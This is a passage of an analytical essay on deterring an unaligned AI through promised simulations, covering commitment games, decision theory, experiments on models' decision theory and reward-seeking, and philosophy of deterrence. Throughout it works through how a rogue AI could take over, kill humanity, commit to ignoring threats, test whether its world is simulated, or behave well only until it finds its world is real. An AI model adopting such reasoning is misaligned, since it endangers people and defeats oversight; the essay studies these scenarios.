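If the argument for the AI is correct, more computing power can make a party worse at bargaining. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky doubted that two highly intelligent players dividing $10 would race to make the logically first move, with the winner taking $9 and the loser $1. He was especially suspicious of any reasoning that made the computationally weaker player the winner.

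Yudkowsky's alternative was to make greedy demands unprofitable. If he thinks $5 each is fair and someone demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for the fair amount. This is true however early or firmly the other player made the demand.

Simulators could treat a refusing AI similarly. They would look at its policy, but instead of doing whatever was best for them at that point, they would punish just often enough to make refusing worse for the AI than complying. In the earlier game, they would punish slightly more than one refusing AI in five. A responder with this policy is much harder to exploit.

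One participant asked why most superintelligences should be expected to behave like this. A newly built one may believe that most others are simulating it and adapting to whatever they find, which would give it good reason to be stubborn. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, simulators would punish one refusing AI in five. This is a better policy for them than always adapting, but it deters only an AI that expects the punishment, and the proposal doesn't make the policy visible to the AI.

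### Programs that read each other

Game theory has a model for players who can inspect each other's reasoning. Each player writes a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His solution is a program of two lines:

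- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. In effect, each player commits to cooperate only with someone who has made the same commitment, and neither has to commit first.

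But this works for too many outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the deterrence game, the simulators can hold the AI to a loss of 1 but no worse, since it can always spare humanity, and the AI can hold the simulators to zero by refusing. So the possible equilibria include the AI sparing humanity under threat, the AI refusing and going unpunished, and a range of compromises. The standoff isn't an equilibrium, because the AI would do better by sparing humanity, but two players who write their programs without knowing what the other will write can still end up in it.

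So players who can read each other's code still race to commit first, but the race happens earlier, when they choose their programs and neither can yet read the other's.

The two-line program is also very fragile, because an extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. These are relatively robust, and in particular they treat opponents that behave identically the same way.

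If two programs each simulate the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld, whose work on such programs is the subject of AXRP's episode *49* (2026), solved this by adding randomness. His program has a small probability, say one in twenty, of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates without running the other, and every program further up the chain then copies that move.

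According to *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, the decision theorist Abram Demski has argued that agents who simulate each other are in effect playing a repeated game. In a repeated game, a player can learn that stubbornness leads to bad outcomes while there is still time to change course. The young AI can't learn this way because it can't simulate the simulators to see how they react.

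### Paying to simulate the other player

The games that Kovařík and colleagues studied in 2023 are closer to the deterrence case, because only one player can simulate the other. Before moving, that player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do and then choose the best reply. The simulated player either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it.

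In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If Bobble has told the AI to defect, it takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would probably cheat, so Alice walks away and neither earns anything.

If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate Bobble first, then in the new equilibrium she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. These odds leave each of them indifferent between their two options. Cheating gets Bobble $150,000 one time in six, which averages $25,000, the same as it gets by cooperating. Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Both do better than when she walked away.

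In this trust game, the simulated player wants the other to know that it will behave. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, by contrast, simulation can only help the simulator. And in a game where the simulated player has to keep a password secret, simulation can hurt both players, because nobody will go into business with a partner who can work out the password and empty the account.

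The most relevant example is a small game in which simulation hurts the simulator. The simulator picks the row and the other player picks the column. Each cell gives the simulator's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player picks Left, which is better for it whichever row the simulator picks. The simulator therefore picks Down and gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player picks Right, knowing that the simulator will see this and reply with Up. The simulator then gets only 1. Refusing to simulate helps only if the column player expects the refusal before choosing, because once it has chosen Right, Up is still the simulator's best reply.

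Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result about a simulator who is rewarded for simulating, and so always does it. The game becomes one in which the simulated player commits first and the simulator responds. In Chicken and in games about threats, this removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator and the one in which both players choose at random, leaving only the equilibrium that favours the simulated player. For simulators who always look and always adapt, this is a mathematical version of the LessWrong commenter's objection that the AI will refuse and they will leave it alone. A simulator can still be better off with this outcome if the alternative was a serious risk of a crash.

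The result assumes that the simulator can predict the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so Alice learns only the probabilities. In a similar trust game, this makes simulation useless. An AI that always cooperates can be replaced by one that cooperates about five times in six, and Alice, who has already paid for the simulation, will still be only just willing to trust it. But she no longer earns enough to cover the cost of the simulation, so she does not simulate and, as in the original game, does not trust the AI.

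Unpredictable choices matter less in the deterrence game, because the AI isn't trying to win the simulators' trust and, if they are responsive, already gets its best outcome by refusing every time. The assumption that the simulator always makes the best reply matters far more. It excludes both bound simulators and those who punish a fixed share of refusing AIs.

The two cases also differ in what happens after the simulation. Alice simulates the AI and then deals with that same AI, so what she learns directly affects how she treats it. The simulators never deal with the AI in base reality. They can reward or punish only the AIs in their simulations, and only the real AI's beliefs about the simulators can affect it.

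## Whether a young AI can bind itself in time

In the 2010 objection, the AI makes itself ignore threats before it reads what humans have written. But AI companies start building a language model by training it on human writing. A young AI of that kind would probably know about Nelson's promise long before it could rewrite itself, so it may be too late to commit in the way the objection describes.

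### What an early commitment needs

To commit to refusing before it learns about the simulators, an AI must meet three conditions:

- It understands why refusing in advance would benefit it.
- It can change itself in a way that lasts.
- It does not yet know about the threat.

To bind itself in time, an AI would need to understand threats and control its own code before it learns about the simulators, and these conditions rarely occur together. A chess program has no information about simulators, but it has no concept of a threat either. A language model trained on much of the Internet can explain Schelling's theory of commitment, but its training data probably includes Nelson's promise too, and its developers control its code. A rogue AI that has escaped from its developers might be able to rewrite itself, but by then it has already learned about the simulators.

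An AI that learned without human text might do things in the right order, but it would have to work out the theory of threats by itself. This is where the first condition conflicts with the third. An AI that understands why it should commit has already imagined the threat in outline. It would naturally go on to think that some simulators might punish it anyway, and once it takes that into account, it is adapting to the simulators. The objection therefore works best for an AI that is clever enough to see why it should commit but stops before considering that simulators might punish it anyway.

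### Training data as a channel for the threat

Nelson made the promise in public so that a future AI could find it. Later writers have addressed the AI more directly. Turchin expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read what humans have written about self-improving AI well before it reads about unrelated subjects. Turchin therefore wrote a message to such AIs, primarily unfriendly ones, to be read early in their development. The message gives about forty arguments for sparing humanity, including Nelson's proposal. Turchin estimates that publishing it raised humanity's chances of survival by on the order of one per cent.

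Matolcsi had a similar purpose, and wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mainly to give the AI evidence that people would run the simulations. The AI only has to conclude that if one civilization produced people who wanted to run them while still unsure of surviving, similar civilizations probably did too, including some that survived. It does not have to believe that Matolcsi in particular will ever be able to reward it.

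The same training data also contains the AI's defence. Anyone who trains a model on LessWrong gives it the 2010 objection along with the threat, as well as many arguments that a sufficiently intelligent agent never gives in to threats. Turchin thinks the existing literature is dangerous because a young AI might take some of it literally, such as the claims that the first AI must take over the world and that our world is not a simulation. A developer who shared this worry might remove writing about AI risk from the training data. That would also remove Nelson's promise and restore some of the ignorance the AI needs in order to refuse.

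### Whether late knowledge spoils a refusal

An AI may still be able to refuse a threat after reading it. Someone who decided years ago never to buy anything from a cold caller can listen to the whole sales pitch and still hang up. Learning about the threat late matters if it changes the AI's policy, or if the AI adopted the policy only because of what it learned. One can argue in several ways that the AI's refusal would not depend on what it has read.

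The AI may be updateless by design, so that it never needs to commit at a particular moment. A commenter on Matolcsi's post, who disliked the prospect, pointed out that an AI built this way would keep reasoning updatelessly until it decided to stop. If its updateless reasoning led it to endorse reasoning that way, it would never stop.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes how strange such reasoning can look. A demon puts a million dollars in the right-hand box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone. The other box holds a thousand dollars. You can see the million, and taking both boxes would get you a thousand dollars more. But under *functional decision theory* (FDT), a close relative of updateless reasoning, you consider what would happen if everyone who follows the theory took both boxes. The demon would have foreseen this and left the right-hand box empty, so according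 to FDT you should take only that box, even though you can see the million.

An AI that follows FDT could treat Nelson's promise like the visible million and refuse despite having read it, but only if FDT recommends refusal. It may not, because the demon only predicts, whereas simulators may have decided to punish whatever they find. With the payoffs used earlier, if the AI would have thought before reading anything that more than one in five simulators were stubborn in this way, its best policy was to give in. Being updateless protects the AI only from being swayed by what it reads later.

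It also assumes that somebody builds an updateless AI. Matolcsi thought that commenters were far too confident of this, and that the first AI to take over might well follow *causal decision theory*, which considers only what an action would cause. If such an AI's world is real, nothing it does can affect simulators in another history, so it gains nothing from them by binding itself. If it is in a simulation, harming the humans will cause the simulators to punish it. It therefore has a reason to spare humanity but no reason to commit to refusal, however early it thinks of the idea. This is a serious gap in the claim that every competent AI would bind itself. Matolcsi supposed that causal reasoning is common among humans, but another commenter disagreed, citing the way people naturally respond to threats.

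Kokotajlo suggests a second reply, which is that an AI can put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to. The AI may have Nelson's promise in its memory without having worked out what follows from it. Turchin tries to use the same technique to help humanity, asking the AI not to read a section of puzzles that might paralyse it until it has acted on the safer parts of the message.

Knowing which thoughts to avoid is difficult, and what the AI does with the humans while it thinks also matters. It has not refused yet if it leaves them alone until it has finished thinking, but if it kills them before then, it has refused in practice without finding out whether that was wise.

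The third reply is that the AI can ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the matter earlier, and do that now. This reply is the weakest for an AI trained on human text. Such an AI could never reason about commitments before it had read about the threat, so it has to invent an earlier self. One version might know only abstract game theory, put the chance of meeting stubborn simulators at 5%, and refuse to give in. Another might also know some human history, put the chance at 30%, and give in. If the AI picks whichever version lets it refuse, it is choosing after reading the threat, and simulators who committed to punish would have committed first.

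Even if the AI knew what its earlier self would have chosen, it would need a reason to comply. Commenters on Matolcsi's post discussed this problem using Parfit's hitchhiker, a well-known puzzle in which a driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. While stranded, the hitchhiker wants to be someone who pays, but once in town, they would be better off not paying. One commenter found it puzzling that an earlier self, who knows less, should overrule a later self who knows more. Another saw no puzzle, because the later self has different incentives. An AI that agreed with the second commenter would keep to an earlier policy only if something forced it to.

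### The AI's other deadline

Matolcsi's scheme also requires the AI to bind itself, but to sparing humanity, and before it is clever enough to test whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could behave well until it found out where it was. In a simulation it would then go on behaving well and collect ten planets, but in base reality it would kill everyone, so real humans would get only a short reprieve.

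The rule covers several ways the AI might test whether its world is simulated. It might build successors intelligent enough to see through the simulators' deception, begin colonizing space so that the simulators had to fake a much larger world, or run computations that it expected to use a great deal of the simulators' computing power. An AI that binds itself first can still conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become increasingly confident that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much, but it will no longer be able to act on that confidence by harming the people on Earth.

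In a footnote, Matolcsi concedes that to change its own goals reliably and permanently, the AI will "basically" have to solve alignment. Like human developers, who want to be sure that an AI more capable than they are keeps the goals they intended, the young AI wants to be sure that its more capable successors all keep its rule about humans. A successor might decide that uploaded copies of people count as the people, or that people can have their billion years of freedom in a very small enclosure. The AI's own developers failed at this kind of problem, so it has good reason to be careful. Under the scheme, the simulators also have their own superintelligent advisers check the work before they reward the AI.

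Matolcsi allows the AI as much time as it needs, and argues that the work will set it back little because it should solve the problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself. But Matolcsi also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. If the AI must also compete with expanding alien civilizations, Matolcsi puts the annual loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. At that rate, an AI that spent ten years on the work would lose at most one ten-millionth of what it could have had. That is still far more than ten planets, so the simulators would have to raise their offer to an AI that cared about the loss.

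A refusal commitment is technically easier in one respect, because it needs to last only until the humans are dead, which might take days, whereas a commitment to spare them has to survive a billion years of upgrades. But the AI must commit to refusing before the threat has influenced its policy, which for a language model may mean before it finishes training. It can commit to sparing humanity later, even after reading everything written about simulators, as long as it has not started to test its world. An undecided AI can also put off killing anyone, since, as Turchin points out, extermination is irreversible and the AI can always do it later. Developers' usual methods of building AI therefore give it a better chance of meeting Matolcsi's deadline than the one in the 2010 objection.

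### AIs that simulations would not deter

Some AIs would harm humans without ever making a refusal commitment. Nelson's 2007 list of things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof" consists mainly of these:

1. The AI destroys the world before it gets round to considering whether it is in a simulation. Nelson later added that this might still be a partial success if the AI changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in.
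2. It reasons about probability in a faulty way that leads it to reject the idea.
3. Its makers believe that their world is real and program this into it as an axiom.
4. It came about through evolution, and acting as though the world was real proved so useful that it evolved as an axiom.
5. It creates a large number of simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it.

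Nelson regarded the first four as irrational, in the sense that AIs in this position would achieve their goals better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. That may be true, but such an AI is hard to beat in a commitment race. It is too hurried or too dogmatic to think about simulators, which gives it the advantage that the clever AI in the 2010 objection had to arrange for itself.

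Matolcsi considers an AI that would never give up a tangible planet for a reward from beings it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI would not manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world, but he acknowledges that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception and would still never take an argument about simulations seriously. The ability to outwit governments probably has little to do with opinions about metaphysics, so this is a real weakness in the scheme.

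An AI racing against its developers or a rival AI might use weapons of mass destruction because they were the quickest way to win. Matolcsi would deduct planets for the people it killed, but a better chance at the whole universe would be worth much more to the AI than a few planets. The simulation argument might persuade it not to kill people needlessly but not stop it from bombing a country in its way.

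The fifth entry on Nelson's list is the most interesting strategically, because the AI would be using the simulators' own method against them. A commenter on Matolcsi's post described how it might work. Suppose humans had a 0.1% chance of winning, and every humanity that wins runs a million deterrence simulations, an average of 1,000 for each history that began in the same position. If every victorious AI then runs 100,000 simulations of its own youth, a young AI will think there is only about a 1% chance that it is in one of the humans' simulations. Each victorious AI would have run a tenth as many simulations as each victorious humanity, and the humans would have to offer a paperclip maximizer about a hundred planets instead of ten to win it over.

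However, an AI that has already conquered its universe gains nothing by reassuring the young AI it used to be. Nelson had in mind an AI that followed something like *evidential decision theory*, which recommends whichever action would be the best news about how things are. For such an AI, deciding to run the simulations is good news about its chances when it was young. A causal AI would have to bind itself in advance to run them, so it would have one more commitment to make in time. Matolcsi did not know how to reason about this strategy, but thought that an AI concerned mainly with survival should still leave the humans alone, because it would give up so little by doing so.

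### Evidence from current models

Researchers cannot test a young AI that is about to take over the world, but they have begun to study how existing language models reason about prediction and distant rewards. The results bear on whether an AI would see any point in committing to ignore remote simulators, and whether those simulators could influence it at all.

A young AI might well see the point of binding itself early, if models' stated opinions are a guide. In tests for *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory as the correct one 100 times out of 100. Models that hold this view have a reason to care what predictors would find in them. It is less clear whether they act on it in games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social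 dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

The two findings may be compatible, since functional decision theory recommends cooperating only with players whose choices are linked to one's own. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Models that appeared to favour copies of themselves were responding to how closely they thought the other player's policy matched their own. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose policy was equally correlated with theirs. Such reasoning would let a young AI count on other AIs to refuse along with it.

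But a willingness to reason this way is not enough. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) argues that acausal interactions could matter a great deal, but in a comment on another experiment, Chan warned that successful cooperation at a distance also requires other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that assumes others will reason as it does can be exploited by those that don't, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 had this weakness. A young AI that refused because it assumed all simulators were responsive would be making a similar mistake.

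Training can also change which decision theory a model favours. In the Kimi experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

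This procedure favours defection even though the players are copies. If 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, the cooperators score about 0 on average and the defectors about 1, so training makes defection more common until every copy defects and they all get nothing. After 70 steps of training on 32 prompts, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from supporting only the evidential theory to supporting only the causal one, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had supported only the evidential theory.

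The experimenters chose this setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. A March 2026 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar from *reward-seekers*, AIs that mainly want to score well in training. It argues that they would probably follow causal decision theory, defect against their own copies and break any commitment that did not physically bind them. If so, deterrence simulations have better prospects than the 2010 objection suggests, because such an AI has no strategic reason to refuse. But it would also abandon a mere resolution to spare humanity as soon as it learned that its world was real, so the simulators would have to insist on a change to its code.

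*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), by Redwood's Alex Mallen, discusses whether remote simulators could influence such an AI. In one case, very close to Nelson's, someone commits to running many copies of an AI in simulated deployments, with different rewards from those its developers have set. Mallen worries that the developers control the local rewards but cannot stop others, such as a rival country, from making competing offers. Training used only the local rewards, which is a reason to expect the AI to ignore distant ones. But distant actors can avoid asking for anything that conflicts with the local rewards, and the AI might follow those actors once the local rewards became weak. An AI that has just taken over the world is in that situation, since its developers can no longer reward or punish it.

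Mallen's case is an argument rather than an experiment, and it is unclear how far current models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models are trained on invented documents about what the model's grader likes and what some other authority, such as its users or the law, likes. The test was run on versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, to see whether further training changed whom the model tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the test was repeated on Olmo 3, an open model. Turchin and Matolcsi also hoped to use documents to give an AI beliefs about who will reward it, but they relied on a few texts among everything an AI reads, while the experimenters wrote documents for the purpose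 and trained the models on them directly.

Developers may also not want an AI to respond to distant incentives at all. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), also by Mallen, warns that adversaries could use such incentives to turn an AI against its developers without gaining access to it. It recommends that developers try to produce AIs that respond only to incentives the developers administer. That is sensible protection against a hostile government, but an AI trained this way might also ignore Nelson's simulators, and so be deterrence-proof if it later escaped and took over.

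## Whether simulators would punish an AI that cannot be deterred

Simulators could easily punish an AI that refuses to be deterred, but they don't have much reason to. They exist only in histories where AI turned out well, so by the time they can run deterrence simulations, nobody they know is in danger. The AIs they want to influence are in other worlds and will never find out whether anyone kept the promise to punish. Michael Vassar worried in 2007 that people might not run the simulations once they were safe, and they have even less reason to if the AI has already decided to ignore them.

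### What it costs to keep the promise

Punishing the AI takes almost no resources. Nelson's simulators shut down an uncooperative AI, and Matolcsi's leave it with a server instead of ten planets, so they save planets whenever an AI refuses. Running the simulation does take resources, and the simulators have to run it even though they expect the AI to refuse. An AI that refuses is therefore betting that nobody will start the simulation, rather than hoping for mercy at the last moment.

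Simulations also raise a moral problem, because an AI that refuses will kill the people in them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that simulators do everything they can to ensure that every being they create ends up happy to exist. He would prefer the simulated humans to be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences, or willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI could tell the difference, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

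The AI itself can't be an actor, because if simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI in base reality would know that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore applies the same rule to the AI, and wants even an uncooperative one to be glad in the end that it was created. This limits how harshly he can treat it. If an AI cares only about surviving, he would guarantee its survival if it handed the world over to a successor aligned with humanity, and give it at most a 25% chance of surviving if it harmed humans unnecessarily. Simulators with these scruples can still deter an AI that gives up little by sparing people, but to have the same effect, a milder punishment has to be more likely.

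### Why they might do it anyway

Some simulators might act out of concern for people in worlds that went badly. Matolcsi does not want AI to kill his friends and their children, and he is willing to give up resources to prevent it in worlds other than his own. He admits that this is a bad trade for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible anywhere, because it gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another. He is therefore relying on a few people who remember the danger and could use part of their own share of the universe to run the simulations.

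Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose arguments Matolcsi was answering, doubted that such people would have the resources to do it. Those who would care most about us live in histories that split from ours only recently, but if our world is doomed, nearly all of theirs are too. More people survive in histories that split off much earlier, but they have a vast number of lost worlds to care about and little to spare for ours. For example, if humanity could survive only where 75 coin tosses all landed differently, about one history in 38 billion trillion would have any survivors. Even if those survivors traded away everything they owned, they would struggle to obtain a single star for the losers.

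Matolcsi replied that the simulators don't have to be nearly the same people as us, and that he would count from humanity's position 200 years ago. This is a good answer about numbers but less reassuring about motives, because simulators who aren't nearly the same people as us wouldn't be saving their own friends.

Simulators who care about other worlds have a reason to want a policy of punishing AIs that refuse. But once a simulated AI has refused, punishing it helps nobody in any world, so they need a further reason to carry out the policy.

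Simulators would have a reason to punish an AI that cannot be deterred if they followed an updateless policy, meaning one chosen as if they did not yet know which worlds will survive. From that position, the scheme resembles insurance, in which people who turn out to be safe give up resources to protect people who turn out not to be. Updateless simulators would keep punishing refusal even after learning that they are safe, provided that the policy makes enough other AIs yield to justify the resources it uses.

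But later people may not reason this way. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, told Anthony DiGiovanni that he no longer fully endorses it, although he still prefers it to any other specific theory. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world and saw no good reason to act as if he also cared about worlds that don't exist. His view is a serious problem for Nelson's original story, in which the rogue AI's future never happens if the friendly AI arrives. It is less of a problem if the lost worlds exist somewhere, perhaps on distant planets or in other branches of a quantum universe, because people can then care about them without an unusual decision theory.

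### Whether a promise made now would bind anyone

Matolcsi wanted people to promise now that they would run the simulations. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, advised against this in the top-rated comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully after the *singularity*, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world, and running the simulations if that still seemed a good idea. He called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and did not want anyone to make stronger commitments than necessary.

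Wei Dai objected that people could not commit to the scheme even if they wanted to, because nothing they do today would bind the people they become after the singularity. He thought this made Matolcsi's argument much weaker, because we don't know what those people will decide.

Turchin answered that the young AI won't know either, so it will put the chance that the promise will be kept at 0.5 and still want to take the deal. In the earlier game, an AI that saw a 50% chance of punishment for refusing would give in, since its threshold was one in five. But not knowing whether something will happen is a poor reason to give it a probability of 0.5. A superintelligence that has read the Internet will know a great deal about how people treat old promises, and it may well have read Wei Dai's comment too.

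Matolcsi explained why he didn't want to leave the decision open. He was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, and he thought it obviously worthwhile to give up a small fraction of the universe to prevent that. But a million years after the singularity, with his friends safe, he would have to give up "10 juicy planets" in a strange trade that no longer seemed worth it. If he had promised only to think carefully, he might then decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He described the commitment as "just my current self yelling at my future self". He was willing to have it apply only if no serious new drawbacks had appeared and the pros and cons looked roughly as they had in 2024.

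Wei Dai didn't see why the future self would keep the commitment. Suppose a child vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich. As an adult, he would just ignore the vow. Ben Pace, another commenter, had known a few adults who made commitments like this to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

Matolcsi conceded that he could not bind anyone, but thought the example supported him if the promise cost little enough to keep. If the child solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures, he would usually keep his word. With a fortune of ten million dollars, that would be ten cents.

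Wei Dai doubted that future people would keep such a promise. People today might keep it because they are uncertain about morality and think they may owe something to their former selves, but he expected that future people would not think so. He also argued that they would miss the money more. Extra money matters less and less to a rich person today, partly because the best uses for it run out. Future utilitarians could spend resources directly on whatever they ultimately value, so the last galaxy would be worth as much to them as the first. Toby Ord estimated that one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost each year, which amounts to three galaxies. A hundred-millionth of it is therefore about 150 galaxies.

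Wei Dai is right that a forum post doesn't commit anyone, but deterrence requires only that enough civilizations are willing to spend resources on punishment. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thought commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions, and that humans and aliens would probably be willing to spend the resources in practice.

Goodwill might plausibly lead simulators to reward AIs that spare humanity, but it is less likely to make anyone simulate an AI that is sure to refuse, since everyone in the simulation would die and nobody would change their mind. To run such simulations reliably, a civilization would probably need either a mechanism that it could not switch off or a belief that it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed.

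### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

During the Cold War, philosophers debated whether such a conviction makes sense when the threat is nuclear retaliation. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out the human race.

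Kavka calls this a *special deterrent situation*. The defender correctly believes that:

- preventing a terrible and unjust offence probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people if it happens;
- the intention would very probably prevent the offence;
- the offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less;
- if the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

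One paradox of deterrence is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to. But a nation's intention to retaliate can itself deter an attack, and if it does, the nation never has to retaliate.

Kavka's other paradox is that a defender who is both rational and good cannot form this intention. Such a defender knows there would be conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and nobody can rationally intend to act against reasons they accept as conclusive.

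Some cases of deterrence are wrong for more ordinary reasons. The intention to retaliate may be too risky or unlikely to work, as the philosopher David Lewis noted in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984).

The simulators' situation is only partly like this. Shutting down an AI that has just killed everyone does not harm the innocent, but letting it kill conscious people in a simulation does. A young AI has no spies among the simulators, which might make bluffing easier, but it can reason about what a civilization like theirs would do. If a good and rational civilization cannot intend to punish an AI that refuses, a clever AI may work this out, and then the bluff will fail.

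### Parfit's slave and the coconut

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit examines a similar problem about self-interest. He imagines people who are *transparent*, meaning they cannot deceive one another, and *never self-denying*, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them might gain by becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. Everyone would believe his threats, so he could enslave the others by threatening to destroy them along with himself.

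The defence is to become a *threat-ignorer*, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten someone he knew to be a threat-ignorer, because he would then have to carry out the threat and suffer for it.

In Parfit's example *My Slavery*, two transparent and never self-denying people are on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. He must leave the slave's life worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb will explode automatically unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number.

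The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer and letting his master see the change. The master might still make a new threat, but doing so would clearly be bad for him too, so the risk is small and the slave is rational to take it. Parfit mentions that the master foolishly failed to threaten to disregard such a change. A commitment to punish hostile AIs avoids this mistake because it covers those that ignore threats.

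In the sequel, *How I End My Slavery*, both men have bad luck. The master briefly forgets that the slave has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave knows that the master always carries out his threats, but he has made himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. So he refuses, and the master blows them both up.

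According to Parfit, refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the slave and better for nobody. The slave himself was "rationally irrational", because he acted on a false belief that had been rational to acquire. It can be rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational even when it isn't.

### Gauthier's defence of carrying out threats

David Gauthier took the opposite view, and his first response to the coconut example was "We are unmoved". *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarizes his argument that if forming an intention serves your interests best, the intention is rational, and therefore so is acting on it. A nation whose deterrent has failed should therefore retaliate.

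He later changed his mind about some threats. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, proposes that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made one. Promises often pass this test. Suppose a farmer about to retire to Florida promises to help with a neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would gain by breaking his promise. But if he keeps it, he is still better off than if he had harvested alone.

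A single threat normally fails the test. Suppose the farmer and the neighbour both maintain a lane they share. The farmer threatens to stop if the neighbour does, and the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer then lets the lane deteriorate, he will be worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained it alone.

Carrying out a threat can still be rational as part of a wider policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier excludes what he calls *apocalyptic threats*, where the loss from one failed threat would be greater than anything the whole policy could gain.

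Gauthier thinks an act can be rational even if it seems pointless when the time comes. In Kavka's "toxin puzzle", a rich scholar who is good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you very ill for a day, but you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thinks drinking it could not be rational, but Gauthier thinks it is, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, and only someone who would drink the toxin can sincerely intend to. The simulators have a similar problem, because by the time they punish an AI, their policy has already deterred as many other AIs as it ever will.

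The simulators do well on Gauthier's test. In the earlier example, where half of all young AIs yielded to them, they did much better than simulators who did nothing, even after using resources to punish the other half.

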